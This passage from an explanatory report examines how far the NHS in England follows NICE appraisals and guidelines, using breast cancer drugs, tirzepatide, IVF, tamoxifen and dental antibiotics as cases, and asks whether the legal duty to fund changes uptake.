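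The study covered 13 positive appraisals. The table gives results for drugs that NICE recommended as part of a woman's first treatment, among women diagnosed after the recommendation. Trastuzumab (Herceptin) and pertuzumab treat cancers with high levels of a protein called HER2. The other three drugs treat cancers that respond to hormones, without high levels of HER2.

| Drug and use | Eligible women treated | Range between regions |
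|---|---|---|
| Trastuzumab, any stage | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Pertuzumab, cancer that has spread | 68% | No clear difference |
| Pertuzumab, before surgery | 29% | 25% to 35% |
| Pertuzumab, after surgery | 12% | 3% to 22% |
| Palbociclib, locally advanced cancer or cancer that has spread | 23% | No clear difference |
| Ribociclib, same use as palbociclib | 2% | Too few patients to compare |
| Abemaciclib, same use as palbociclib | 2% | Too few patients to compare |

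Some of the low percentages make underuse look worse than it is. A woman who takes palbociclib, ribociclib or abemaciclib does not need the other two. Overall, 27% of eligible women received one of the three drugs, as did 49% of those whose cancer had spread.

The figures for pertuzumab given before or after surgery have a different weakness. NICE recommended it only for women whose cancer had a high risk of returning, and after surgery only if the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The researchers counted all women with HER2-positive cancer at the relevant stages as eligible, so uptake among women who met NICE's criteria was probably higher than the table shows.

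Uptake was even harder to measure for drugs used after a relapse or an earlier treatment. The databases did not reliably identify the women who had reached that point, so the study calculated uptake as a share of a much larger group. For example, 2% of that group received eribulin, which NICE recommends after at least two rounds of chemotherapy. That figure is a poor guide to how many women who needed the drug went without it.

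The researchers compared regions because individual hospital trusts had too few patients. The gap for pertuzumab after surgery is the widest, but it is based on only nine months of diagnoses. The trastuzumab figures are more reliable because they cover nearly 17,000 women over six years. NICE had recommended trastuzumab for all the relevant stages by 2006, yet a woman's chance of receiving it still varied by region after the researchers allowed for age, other illnesses and type of cancer.

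Age made a much bigger difference. Among women with early HER2-positive cancer, 78% of those in their fifties received trastuzumab, compared with 52% of those in their seventies and 9% of those aged 80 or over. Other illnesses did not fully explain the gap. Gannon and colleagues suggest that oncologists hesitate to give newer drugs to older women because trials have included so few of them. Use fell with age in every region, which suggests that clinical decisions contributed more to the gap than local budgets did.

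Use of several drugs rose around the time NICE recommended them. The number of women starting palbociclib rose by about 17 per 1,000 eligible women each month among those diagnosed in the year before the recommendation was published, and by 3.5 per 1,000 each month among those diagnosed afterwards. The earlier rise is partly because women diagnosed before publication could start the drug after it.

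Use of pertuzumab for cancer that had spread did not jump in this way, because the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate NHS budget, was already paying for it. Use still grew from 34% of women diagnosed in 2014–15 to 75% of those diagnosed in 2019. A rise in use at the time of publication does not show whether the mandate caused it.

The study could not include women under 50, and some hospitals may have sent incomplete records, which would make use of the newest drugs look lower than it was. The databases also don't record why a woman went untreated. She might have refused the drug, been too ill for it or never heard of it.

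### Differences between local commissioners

Few other studies can count eligible patients as precisely. For drugs that GPs prescribe, studies usually divide prescriptions by the number of people registered with practices in each area instead. *Weight Management Prescribing in England*, a conference paper by Andrews and Gimma from November 2026, did this for the weight-loss drug tirzepatide (Mounjaro). In December 2025 the rate ranged from 1.36 per 1,000 registered patients in Dorset to 8.8 in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, more than six times as high.

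The variation was similar when Andrews and Gimma adjusted for differences in obesity between areas, using the number of patients on GPs' obesity registers. Use of orlistat, a much older drug, varied even more, from 0.054 per 1,000 in Northamptonshire to 1.31 in the Black Country.

These figures cannot show which ICBs are meeting their legal duty. Doctors prescribe tirzepatide for both type 2 diabetes and obesity, under separate NICE recommendations. The health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that national prescribing data do not distinguish between the two uses (Hodgson (2026), in *Tirzepatide*). An area with a high rate may therefore be treating more people with diabetes. The data also cover only GP practices, so they miss patients who get the drug from a specialist clinic.

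### Twelve years to make tirzepatide available

Tirzepatide is the hardest test so far of the duty to fund, because so many people are eligible. In December 2024 NICE recommended it for adults with a BMI of at least 35 and at least one weight-related illness, with a lower BMI threshold for some ethnic groups. NICE estimated that 3.4 million people qualified. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Commissioning pharmacies would be ‘most effective way’ to meet weight-loss demand*, NHS England told MPs in June 2026 that treating them all would cost £15 billion and take up 20% of GPs' capacity. Clare Hambling, its clinical director for obesity, said the drug was cost-effective for each patient but the number of patients made it hard to afford.

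NHS England asked for a funding variation of 12 years instead of the usual three months. It argued that most GP practices had no weight management service to build on and that staff needed training. It also said the NHS would otherwise have to close existing services to free up resources.

NICE agreed, saying that it should be cautious about requiring services that NHS England did not think it could provide safely and fairly. The consultation documents left out the details of those services, so respondents had little to judge the request on. Some thought that NHS England relied too heavily on GPs and had overestimated the work the drug would create for them.

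By law, NICE had to set a maximum period, and it chose 12 years but said the NHS could probably finish much sooner. It will review progress within three years and may then shorten the timetable. It expects the NHS to fund the drug for at least 220,000 people in the first three years, about 6% of those eligible.

From March 2025, ICBs had to pay for tirzepatide for every eligible patient in a specialist weight management service. From June 2025, they also had to pay for it through GPs or other local services, but only for priority groups. NHS England's *Interim Commissioning Guidance* defines these groups by BMI and by how many of five conditions a patient has: type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease, abnormal blood fats and sleep apnoea. The first group has a BMI of at least 40 and at least four of the conditions. People with a BMI of 35 to 39.9 and at least four conditions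 join in the second year, and people with a BMI of at least 40 and three conditions join in the third.

NICE's recommendation covers a woman with a BMI of 45, diabetes and high blood pressure, but she has no right to the drug through her GP in the first three years. She can get it through a specialist service if her area has one and it accepts her. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Labour MP Danny Beales told a June hearing that 15 ICBs were restricting access to weight management services, that some seemed to provide none and that no law required them to provide any. NHS England's guidance also allows ICBs to admit only the priority groups to specialist services. An ICB can therefore pay for every eligible patient in its specialist clinic and still keep the number small by controlling who gets in.

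### What patients could get by late 2026

Many ICBs were slow to start prescribing, even to the priority groups. The medical journal *The BMJ* sent freedom of information requests to all 42 ICBs and heard back from 40. By September 2025, more than two months after the start date for GPs, only 18 confirmed that they had begun prescribing in line with the national plan (BMJ Group). In London, one of the five ICBs had started.

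A lack of funding was part of the problem. NHS England expected 70% of eligible patients to come forward, but only nine ICBs confirmed that they had received enough to treat that many. Four had enough for a quarter or less, including Coventry and Warwickshire, which had enough for 21%. Jonathan Hazlehurst of the University of Birmingham calculated that the first year's funding covered only about a tenth of the 220,000 people due to be treated over three years.

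NHS England set each ICB's allocation based on how common obesity was in its area. The amount does not rise if more patients ask for treatment, and an ICB can spend it on something else. But a small allocation does not reduce the legal duty, so Coventry and Warwickshire still had to pay for any priority patient whose doctor prescribed the drug. Five ICBs told *The BMJ* that they were already considering tighter criteria or rationing.

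By March 2026, some integrated care boards (ICBs) had added their own eligibility criteria for Mounjaro. Pulse's *ICBs ration Mounjaro prescribing by GPs with additional eligibility criteria* reports that Lancashire and South Cumbria offered the drug only to people living in the most deprived areas. South Yorkshire planned to require later groups to have made a supported attempt to lose weight in the previous two years. Humber and North Yorkshire's exclusions included patients with unstable mental illness or an eating disorder.

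Some of these exclusions may be for safety, but NICE had asked NHS England to consider severe and long-lasting mental illness when it decided whom to prioritise. The rule in Lancashire and South Cumbria is harder to defend under the mandate because it excludes patients in the national priority group based on where they live, a restriction that NICE's recommendation does not contain.

A patient also needs someone to prescribe the drug and monitor its effects, and how GPs are paid for this changed in 2026. Many ICBs had been paying practices under local agreements. In April NHS England moved the money into the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a voluntary national scheme that rewards practices for meeting targets. *Nhs Weight Loss Jab Funding* (Bennett, 2026) describes an investigation by Pulse, which found that by November 21 of the 36 remaining ICBs had withdrawn their local payments, nine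 had never made any and only four still did.

The withdrawals were at least partly a transfer rather than a cut. North East London ICB's *NEL Weight Management Services Update for 2026/27* explains that NHS England used the ICBs' obesity allocations to pay for the new national targets. GPs' representatives objected that the new payments would not cover the work. Cheshire and Merseyside ICB says that practices do not have to take part, and that a patient who meets the criteria is not guaranteed treatment. An ICB can therefore have money for the drug while an eligible patient has no GP willing to prescribe it.

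Hodgson accepted at the June hearing that the roll-out was too slow. The committee's October report was more severe, calling the plans "unambitious", according to Hits Radio's *MPs criticise NHS rollout of weight-loss drug Mounjaro*, and saying they would reach a "woefully small number of people". Wilkinson (2026), in *Overhaul NHS access to weight loss drugs and surgery, MPs urge*, reports that the committee also called the failure to provide consistent obesity care "indefensible". Provision of bariatric surgery is patchy too, and the committee wants the NHS to at least double the rate of surgery.

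The NHS can lawfully make most of the 3.4 million people wait, because NICE extended the deadline. Any breaches would concern the much smaller priority groups, for which the national figures are weakest. In March 2026, Hodgson told Parliament that tirzepatide prescribing had risen between April and December 2025, but could not say how many of the patients were taking it for obesity.

### Who checks that commissioners comply

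At the June hearing, Beales asked NHS England how it held ICBs to account when they did not commission services in line with NICE's recommendations. Aidan Fowler, NHS England's deputy medical director, replied that it was "about to get better at this". He pointed to new data and the incentives for GPs, but mentioned no penalty. Hambling added that the national obesity audit receives no data from GP practices, although GPs are supposed to be one of the main ways for patients to get the drug.

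Much of the checking therefore depends on what ICBs report about themselves. Hambling told the committee that every ICB had assured NHS England it had a route to treatment outside specialist clinics. She was answering Paulette Hamilton, an MP on the committee, who had said that GPs were sending patients away. Similarly, in the early 2000s, an interviewee told Sheldon and colleagues that the trust had asked whether the department complied but nobody had looked through its records.

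The NHS has since begun to collect better information. It asks ICBs to report their tirzepatide prescribing so that it can check this against the priority groups and plan future funding, according to *Prescribing activity of tirzepatide (Mounjaro) in primary care settings*, an NHS data page last edited in May 2026. The reports should show whether the people receiving the drug belong to those groups, but totals for patients treated will not show how many others asked for it and were refused.

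Regulation 7 sets no fine for a commissioner that breaks it. NHS England has a general power to direct an ICB that is failing to carry out its functions, and a patient can ask the High Court to review a refusal. Going to court is slow and expensive, and patients can do so only if they know they were entitled to the drug. Much of the public evidence about individual ICBs and tirzepatide has come from journalists' freedom of information requests.

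ICBs also have fewer people to do the work. In March 2025 NHS England told them to cut their running costs by about half, and mergers have since reduced their number from 42 to 36. They have had to make these cuts while setting up a new obesity service and reporting on who uses it.

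## What force do clinical guidelines have, and are they followed?

Regulation 7 obliges commissioners to pay for treatments that NICE recommends in an appraisal, but a clinical guideline does not oblige them to pay for anything. Their legal duties towards guidelines mostly concern how they reach a decision, not what they decide. Compliance has ranged from almost none to almost complete. Very few ICBs fund the fertility treatment that NICE has recommended since 2004, while dentists nearly stopped giving certain antibiotics within a few years of NICE advising against them.

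### What a commissioner must do with a guideline

Mr Justice Jay set out the duties in the High Court case *Rose, R (on the application of) v Thanet Clinical Commissioning Group* (2014). Elizabeth Rose was 25 and had severe Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Her doctors recommended a bone marrow transplant with chemotherapy that would probably make her infertile, so she wanted to freeze her eggs first. Egg freezing would cost £4,050, which she could not afford. NICE's fertility guideline recommended offering it to women in her position, but Thanet CCG, her local commissioner in Kent, refused to pay.

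When her solicitors pointed to the guideline, the CCG replied, "NICE guidelines are guidelines: they are not mandatory." That was correct, and her lawyers dropped their original argument that NICE's recommendation gave her a right to the treatment. The regulations do not specify what commissioners must do with NICE's advice. But Jay reasoned that NICE's power to issue it would have no practical use if commissioners could ignore it. The NHS Constitution also gives patients a right to expect local decisions to be made rationally, after proper consideration of the evidence.

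He concluded that a commissioner must take account of a guideline when it writes its general policy on a treatment. If the policy departs from the guideline, the commissioner must give clear reasons, and it cannot justify the departure simply by disagreeing with NICE about the science.

The ban on disputing the science is the strictest of these rules, and Jay admitted that he had wavered over it. He relied on a 1990s case about beta interferon, a drug for multiple sclerosis. A health authority had disregarded a government circular on the drug because it thought the drug needed more testing. The court held that the authority had to take the circular into account and could not set it aside just because it disagreed. Thanet CCG argued that NICE's guidelines were not national policy in the same sense. Jay was not persuaded, because NICE is a national body and intends its guidelines to apply throughout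 the country.

The judge also considered whether the CCG's reasons made sense, in case a higher court disagreed with him. In 2004 NICE had advised telling women that egg freezing had very limited success. In 2013 it reviewed newer evidence, dropped the warning and made a "strong" recommendation. NICE uses the word "offer" for strong recommendations, meaning it is confident that the treatment will do more good than harm for most patients and be cost effective. It uses "consider" for weaker recommendations and "must" for legal duties.

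The CCG's advisers concentrated on one trial, in which 18 of 48 women became pregnant from eggs frozen by a fast method and 4 of 30 from eggs frozen slowly. They objected that women about to have chemotherapy would be less healthy than the women in the trial, and that ordinary clinics would have less experience. Jay accepted that these were reasonable comments on the trial, but held that it was irrational to base the policy on them because NICE must have known them too. The CCG had also called the evidence "absent", although NICE had cited two other trials in which most of the frozen eggs survived thawing.

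Commissioners still have wide discretion to refuse. Jay said that Thanet CCG could have found other reasons for not following NICE, though he did not list them. The obvious one is money, since commissioners have a duty to break even and the courts have long accepted that commissioners must make difficult choices. A commissioner that accepts NICE's evidence but gives other services a higher priority is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that says the treatment doesn't work.

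Jay also criticised the CCG for paying to freeze sperm but not eggs without properly considering the effect on equality. The CCG had done little more than note a gender issue, and the studies supporting sperm freezing were themselves of poor quality. But he rejected the argument that the difference in funding was direct sex discrimination, because eggs and sperm differ biologically.

### Why Ms Rose lost

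Jay held that the CCG's new policy was unlawful, but he dismissed Ms Rose's claim because she was challenging a different decision, the CCG's refusal to make an exception for her to its general policy. Her doctor had requested the exception in May 2013. To qualify, she had to be significantly different from other patients and likely to benefit significantly more.

The CCG's team refused because other patients, such as people with cancer, also lose their fertility to treatment. Jay agreed that the right comparison was with everyone about to have this kind of treatment. The severity of the patient's Crohn's disease did not make her need for egg freezing unusual, and her youth, distress and lack of money were not clinical reasons. The team had no power to question the CCG's general policy, so it had no duty to consider the guideline.

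The timing also counted against her. When the team last refused to reopen her case, in March 2014, the general policy in force dated from 2009. Her barrister did not challenge that policy, and Jay thought it had been a lawful response to the weaker evidence available at the time. The new policy took effect on 1 April, two weeks after the refusal and a week before the hearing. Jay did not think the CCG had been unreasonably slow to replace the old policy, since it had taken just over a year to respond to a guideline that raised many other questions.

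The judge noted that the CCG would have to consider what his ruling meant for its new policy. That was little help to Ms Rose, whose doctors could delay the chemotherapy by only four to six weeks. Even if she could have challenged the new policy directly, the CCG could have reconsidered and refused again for a better reason. Sheikh (2026) reports in *Where you live shouldn't determine your access to fertility care* that fertility care for people having cell therapies still varies across England.

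### Three cycles of IVF

NICE's recommendation on IVF (in vitro fertilisation) is the best-known guideline recommendation that commissioners do not follow. Since 2004 NICE has recommended three full cycles for eligible women under 40. Its *Quality statement 5* covers women with a diagnosed cause of infertility for whom other treatments are unsuitable or have failed, women with unexplained infertility who have been trying to conceive for at least two years, and women who have had 12 cycles of artificial insemination.

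A full cycle starts with one round of treatment to stimulate the ovaries. It ends when a transfer leads to pregnancy or doctors have transferred every viable embryo, including any they froze. Many ICBs limit the number of transfers and so offer only a partial cycle, which can leave a couple with frozen embryos that the NHS will not pay to use.

The government publishes each ICB's policy in *NHS-funded in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in England*. In September 2025, 38 of the 42 ICBs then in existence divided as follows, while the other four had policies under review:

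| Maximum number of cycles | ICBs offering full cycles | ICBs offering partial cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 6 |
| One | 7 | 20 |

The two ICBs that offered three full cycles were North East London, and North East and North Cumbria. Many ICBs also set their own eligibility rules. Three of those offering a single partial cycle stopped at age 35, and most refused treatment if either partner already had a child, even from an earlier relationship. North East and North Cumbria had that rule too, so some women there could not get the three cycles.

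Early in 2026, the fertility charity PET (2026) found that two of the 42 integrated care boards (ICBs) had policies consistent with NICE's recommendation. Another 29 funded one cycle, but 19 of those funded only a partial cycle. PET's *Tracking fairness and equity in fertility treatment* reports that the charity had counted three compliant ICBs in 2024.

Several ICBs have recently cut what they offer. Nine of the ten areas within Cheshire and Merseyside used to fund two or three cycles, but in February 2026 the ICB adopted a single-cycle policy for all ten. It said this would remove local variation, save about £1.3 million a year and bring it into line with most other parts of England. So it justified departing from NICE's recommendation partly on the grounds that other ICBs had done the same.

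In April NHS Greater Manchester also moved to one cycle of IVF. It had previously offered between one and three, depending on the borough. PET's *South Yorkshire cuts NHS-funded IVF to one cycle* reports that South Yorkshire went from two cycles to one, although over 80% of people who answered its consultation wanted to keep two. NICE meant its recommendation to apply everywhere, but Greater Manchester and Cheshire and Merseyside have each removed the differences within their areas by offering everyone less than NICE recommends.

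Kent and Medway, the ICB that now covers Thanet, changed its IVF criteria in April 2026. It then reviewed how it had made that decision and went back to the previous policy while it carries out a full review. According to NHS Kent and Medway's *NHS-funded IVF in Kent and Medway* (2026), women can have up to two cycles and four embryo transfers under the restored policy. This is less than NICE recommends.

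Funding three cycles of IVF everywhere would not cost much by NHS standards. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) estimates the extra cost at £9.7 million a year across England, about a quarter of the £40 million that triggers the budget impact test for a new drug. A cycle costs £3,764. Where three are available, NICE expects patients to complete only 1.3 on average, because some become pregnant on the first attempt and others respond badly or find the treatment too hard to continue. The estimate assumes that the NHS would keep paying for about 24% of IVF patients. It would be too low if the extra cycles led more people to seek NHS treatment instead of paying privately.

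NICE reaffirmed the recommendation on 31 March 2026. PET reports that the updated guideline also advises considering up to three more cycles if the first three fail. The fertility regulator, the HFEA, welcomed the update in *Fertility Trends* and described IVF as value for money for the NHS. It also noted that the NHS paid for only 27% of IVF cycles in 2023 and was funding fewer each year.

Ministers have decided not to force ICBs to comply. In a parliamentary answer on 24 April 2026, the health minister Karin Smyth said there were "no plans to introduce statutory duties" on IVF cycles (Smyth (2026), in *IVF*). She expected ICBs to "consider and reflect" the guideline in their decisions, which is only slightly more than the law already requires. She added that the government was assessing what each area provides so that it could produce material to help every ICB implement the guideline in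 full.

PET made its count before 1 April 2026, when six new ICBs replaced 12 old ones (NHS England, *Integrated care in your area*). NHS England's *Integrated Care Board Establishment and Abolition Order 2026* (2026) abolished neither of the two that complied, so the current figure is two out of 36 if their policies have not changed. PET's *NHS Fertility Funding Tracker*, last reviewed on 27 October 2026, lists local policies but gives no new total. PET expects some of the merged ICBs to adopt a single policy across their new areas. Recent mergers of local policies have tended to reduce the number of cycles.

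### A drug to prevent breast cancer

ICBs decide how many cycles of IVF to fund, and an individual doctor has little say in it. Other recommendations depend more on clinicians. In June 2013 NICE recommended tamoxifen, a long-established treatment for breast cancer, to prevent the disease in women at increased risk. These women have a lifetime risk of at least 17%, often because of their family history. Tamoxifen reduces cases among them by over a third. NICE recommended raloxifene as an alternative for postmenopausal women.

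*Impact of NICE guidance on tamoxifen prescribing in England 2011–2017* (Curtis, Walker and Goldacre, 2018) used an interrupted time series to see how prescribing changed. The data covered every prescription that pharmacies dispensed for about 8,000 GP practices, which the researchers converted into standard daily doses per 1,000 women aged 35 to 74. Specialist clinics often start the treatment, but GPs normally take over the prescribing, so the data should include most of the women taking the drug.

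Before the guideline, GPs prescribed a steady 137 or so doses per 1,000 women each month, enough for four or five women in every 1,000 to take the drug daily. After NICE published its recommendation, prescribing began to climb slowly, with no immediate jump. The monthly increase rose from 0.07 doses per 1,000 women, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, to 0.40.

Nationally, the change was equivalent to about 151 more women taking tamoxifen each month, which had added up to about 6,440 women by December 2016. Use of raloxifene was falling, but it fell more slowly after the guideline. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this slower decline represented another 2,010 women. The total was about 8,450, or 1.7% of the 500,000 women who may have been eligible.

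Most of the other women would probably have refused the drug. In earlier English studies, only about 10% of eligible women accepted preventive treatment. At that rate, if doctors had offered it to all 500,000, 50,000 would have taken it, about six times as many as did. Curtis and colleagues also tried a lower figure of 8%, because some of the 500,000 would have been unsuitable for reasons such as pregnancy. On that assumption, the NHS treated about a fifth of the women it could have. The researchers calculate that the treatment given would prevent 384 cancers over 20 years, compared with as many as 1,818 if doctors had offered it to every eligible woman.

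These estimates depend on acceptance rates from trials and specialist clinics, and women in ordinary practice might be less willing. The prescribing data also do not separate prevention from treatment, so more breast cancer patients taking tamoxifen could have contributed to the rise. Curtis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain a change of slope in 2013.

Prescribing in Greater Manchester provides some support for their view. A research project there had already offered tamoxifen to women at increased risk in 2011 and 2012, and some had started taking it. If the national rise came from women newly taking the drug for prevention, it should therefore have been smaller in Greater Manchester. After the guideline, growth in prescribing did slow there while it sped up in the rest of England, although local policies could also have held it back.

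In a survey that Curtis and colleagues cite, half of GPs knew that tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer and only a quarter knew of NICE's guideline. Prescribing still rose slightly across practices of all kinds, rather than mainly in a few well-informed ones, perhaps because each specialist clinic sees patients from many practices.

### Antibiotics before dental treatment

Clinicians responded far more strongly when NICE advised against using antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, a rare heart infection that kills about 30% of patients within a year. Bacteria from the mouth cause a substantial share of cases, so for decades dentists had given people with vulnerable hearts a dose of antibiotics before procedures such as extractions. In the year to March 2008, dentists and doctors in England issued about 2,300 such prescriptions per million people.

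In April 2008 NICE advised against giving antibiotics to prevent endocarditis in anyone having dental treatment. It had found no randomised trials showing that the antibiotics worked and was worried about adverse reactions. Its economic analysis assumed that they did not work and concluded that they were not cost effective. American and European heart specialists continued to recommend them for patients at the highest risk.

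*Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions* (Thornhill, Prendergast and colleagues, 2026) compared what happened next in England and Scotland. National prescribing records are an unusually good measure of how often patients received prophylaxis, because dentists and doctors gave it as a single large dose, 3 g of amoxicillin or 600 mg of clindamycin, that has almost no other use in the UK.

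NICE's guidelines do not apply in Scotland, but Scotland's chief dental officer advised dentists to follow this one. The advice did not cover Scottish GPs, who could follow the European recommendations instead. Thornhill and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in one place with the change in another. They compared the four years before the guideline with the four years from April 2014 to March 2018.

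| Measure | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions per million people a year, before | 2,536 | 1,920 |
| Prescriptions per million people a year, after | 220 | 313 |
| Change in all prescriptions | −91.3% | −83.7% |
| Change in dentists' prescriptions | −92% | −92% |
| Change in GPs' prescriptions | −86% | +16% |
| Endocarditis admissions per million people a year, before | 26.0 | 24.8 |
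| Endocarditis admissions per million people a year, after | 44.0 | 30.7 |

Prescribing fell to 16.3% of its earlier level in Scotland and 8.7% in England, so Scottish prescribing ended up 88% higher relative to where each country started. The comparison assumes that prescribing in the two countries would have followed similar trends if the advice had been the same, as it did before 2008.

Prescribing fell steeply from a stable level in both England and Scotland, starting in the year NICE published its guideline. This fall is better evidence of the guideline's full effect than the gap between the countries, because Scottish dentists also received NICE's advice. Thornhill and colleagues say that dentists in England had a contractual duty to follow NICE, while those in Scotland did not. Dentists' prescribing fell by 92% in both countries, so the contract seems to have made little difference.

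Following the guideline may have harmed patients. Admissions for endocarditis had been stable before 2008, then rose by 7.0% a year in England and 4.6% a year in Scotland. By March 2025 England had had about 17,000 more admissions than if the earlier trend had continued. Thornhill and colleagues think the loss of antibiotics could explain some of the rise, but do not claim to have proved it. Their data did not show which bacteria caused each infection. Kidney dialysis and implanted heart devices, which also affect the risk, were more common in England, but Scotland had more injecting drug use, which should have pushed its admissions up. Some of the researchers had already called on NICE to review its advice, so they were not neutral.

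In 2016 NICE changed its wording to say that it did not recommend the antibiotics "routinely", but it did not explain when they might be appropriate. In 2018 a Scottish dental programme advised dentists to consider them for patients at high risk. Between the four years before that advice and the four years to March 2025, prescribing rose by 69% in Scotland and fell by 16% in England. NICE did not direct clinicians throughout the UK to the Scottish advice until November 2024. English dentists therefore largely kept to the recommendation for years after NICE had begun to soften it.

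### Procedures that hospitals did not cut back

Advice to stop a practice does not always work as well. In *Trends in procedures for infertility and caesarean sections*, Chamberlain, Martin and colleagues (2013) examined three practices that NICE had advised against in 2004: taking a biopsy of the womb lining to investigate infertility, operating on varicoceles (enlarged veins in the scrotum) to treat infertility in men, and planning a caesarean to stop a mother passing hepatitis B or C to her baby. NICE later repeated the advice in a series of reminders about practices the NHS should abandon.

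The researchers used English hospital records from April 1998 to March 2010. Their software looked for points at which a trend changed, without using the date of NICE's advice. If hospitals had responded, the software should have found a downturn soon after 2004, but it found none for any of the three.

Among women under 40 admitted for infertility, the rate of biopsies rose by 6.0% a year until 2003, by 1.5% a year until 2007 and then by 12.8% a year. The number of biopsies fell over the whole period, from 2,859 to 2,162 a year, but admissions for infertility fell faster, so a woman admitted in 2010 was more likely to have a biopsy than a woman admitted in 1998.

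Varicocele operations showed no clear trend, with 49 in the first year and 48 in the last. Fewer than 5% of the men's hospital episodes involved one, so most surgeons may have been following the advice before NICE gave it. Planned caesareans rose by 4.9% a year throughout among women with hepatitis, and by 1.3% a year after 2004 among other women.

The caesarean figures are the hardest to interpret. The records do not give the reason for the operation, and a woman with hepatitis may need one because her baby is breech. They also seem to miss many women with hepatitis. In 2008 hepatitis was recorded in 0.11% of women giving birth, while antenatal screening found hepatitis B alone in 0.35%. Some specialists also disagreed with NICE about whether caesareans protected the baby. Experts generally agreed that the biopsies were a poor way to predict fertility, yet hospitals carried them out at an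 increasing rate.

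## Is the duty to fund what makes the difference?

The duty to fund probably raises the use of some expensive treatments, but the evidence is indirect. The national figures collected by Sheldon and colleagues mostly stop at about the date the duty began, and the study of breast cancer drugs covers women diagnosed more than a decade later. Neither shows how much the same treatment would have been used at the same time if commissioners had been free to refuse it. Comparing appraisals with guidelines does not show this either, because they differ in many ways besides the duty to fund.

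### Why a simple comparison misleads

Whether the duty to fund appears to increase uptake depends on which guideline is used for comparison. About 64% of eligible women received trastuzumab, which commissioners must fund. Guidelines carry no such duty, and only two of the 42 ICBs (5%) had IVF policies consistent with NICE's guideline. But antibiotic prescribing before dental treatment fell by 91% in England after another NICE guideline advised against it.

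The percentages also measure different things. The trastuzumab figure is a share of patients, the IVF figure is a share of commissioners, and the antibiotics figure is a fall in prescriptions. An ICB that pays for one cycle of IVF counts as not following NICE, although its patients get some treatment.

A company normally promotes a new drug to doctors and earns money from every prescription. No company profits similarly when a dentist stops prescribing antibiotics. Tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer had a similar disadvantage, because it had been off patent for years and manufacturers had little reason to promote a new use. Its slow uptake could be due as much to the lack of promotion as to the lack of a mandate.

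Drugs are also easier to adopt than most of what guidelines recommend. A hospital that already gives chemotherapy can use another cancer drug in the same clinic, while following a guideline may require doctors to give up something they are used to doing.

NICE usually appraises a drug around its launch, when its use would probably grow even without a duty to fund it. According to NICE, prescribing rose during 2025 for 73.6% of the medicines it had recommended. That would be evidence that the duty increases prescribing only if prescribing rose less often for similar medicines that commissioners did not have to fund.

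The early appraisals show how much these differences can matter. The 12 that Sheldon and colleagues studied all came from the same NICE programme, and none carried a legal duty when NICE issued it. But the use of taxanes and orlistat rose, while the range of hearing aids stayed the same. Drugs covered by the duty could therefore have higher uptake than guidelines even if the duty had no effect.

Uptake varies just as widely among digital products. Hill, Boland and Hewitt, in *Will the New National HealthTech Access Programme (NHAP) Improve Access*, searched the formularies, prescribing guidance and care pathways of all 36 ICBs for three mental health products that NICE had recommended. SilverCloud was available in every ICB, even without a funding mandate, while Sleepio was available in 28% and iCT-PTSD in 8%. The researchers work for a consultancy and chose only three products, and a product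 can be available without many patients using it.

### Sorting the cases by cost

A fairer comparison separates recommendations that cost extra money from those that do not. In the table, "costly" means a commissioner or hospital has to find extra money, and "cheap" means following NICE costs little or saves money. The early appraisals are in the bottom row because their figures mostly predate the mandate.

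| | Costly to follow | Cheap to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to fund** | Trastuzumab: 64% of eligible women treated | No drug with good data |
| | Pertuzumab for breast cancer that has spread: 75% of women diagnosed in 2019 | Nearest case: cost-saving devices under an NHS England policy, offered by over three-quarters of eligible providers on average |
| | Tirzepatide: 18 of 40 ICBs confirmed that they were prescribing to plan by September 2025 | |
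| **No duty to fund** | Three cycles of IVF: 2 of 42 ICBs | Antibiotics before dental treatment: prescriptions down 91% |
| | Defibrillators and hearing aids: no visible change | Wisdom teeth: over 90% of extractions met NICE's criteria |
| | Taxanes and orlistat: use rose | Tamoxifen to prevent cancer: about a fifth of the likely takers treated |
| | | Womb biopsies for infertility: rate among women admitted kept rising |

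The table suggests that a mandate is often unnecessary when a recommendation is cheap to follow. NHS staff surveyed by Sheldon and colleagues attributed the good results on wisdom teeth to advice that cost little to follow, involved a single specialty, and had professional support and strong evidence. From the whole study, the researchers similarly thought the NHS was more likely to follow guidance that professionals supported, that rested on stable and convincing evidence, and that brought no extra or unfunded costs. They also thought it helped if an organisation had a good system for tracking NICE's guidance and if the professionals involved did not work in isolation.

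A funding mandate directly changes only one of these conditions, the one about money. It obliges the commissioner to pay, but it can't make doctors believe the evidence or change their habits. The mandate should therefore matter most when a recommendation costs money and professionals already want to follow it. They will probably follow a cheap recommendation they agree with even without a mandate, and if they disagree with a recommendation, the money may go unspent.

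### Cases that fit, and cases that don't

IVF fits this explanation well. The fertility regulator welcomed NICE's guideline, but Cheshire and Merseyside ICB cut its offer, partly to save money. A legal duty to fund IVF would have prevented the cut. Nobody has tried such a duty for IVF, however, so the case shows only what can happen without one.

Hip replacements show why professional agreement matters. NICE told surgeons to use artificial hips with a good ten-year record, or with at least three years of results suggesting they would match it. But it did not list the hips that qualified, and the NHS purchasing agency was slow to publish that information and later withdrew it. Surgeons told Sheldon and colleagues that the guidance overlooked how complex the surgery was, and some thought that newer hips fixed without cement would eventually prove more durable. A duty to pay for the recommended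 hips would not have settled that disagreement, nor would a duty to pay for paclitaxel have settled oncologists' doubts about using it for ovarian cancer.

Taxanes for breast cancer are harder to explain. NICE's advice seems to have led to funding for them without a mandate. Marketing may have helped too, although gemcitabine and vinorelbine, two lung cancer drugs that also had manufacturers to promote them, did not show the same rise. But the confidence interval for the change in gemcitabine's monthly growth rate ran from −36% to +37%, so a large effect in either direction is possible.

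Trastuzumab is also hard to explain by clinicians' agreement with the guidance. Commissioners had to pay for it and oncologists had used it for years, yet uptake still varied by region and fell steeply with age. Oncologists may not have been convinced of its value for older women, but the explanation becomes impossible to test if the meaning of "agreement" changes after each disappointing result.

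Two of the cheap recommendations also failed with little sign of disagreement. For tamoxifen, the obstacle was probably that many GPs had not heard of its use for prevention, and for womb biopsies it was probably habit. A duty to fund them would not have removed either obstacle.

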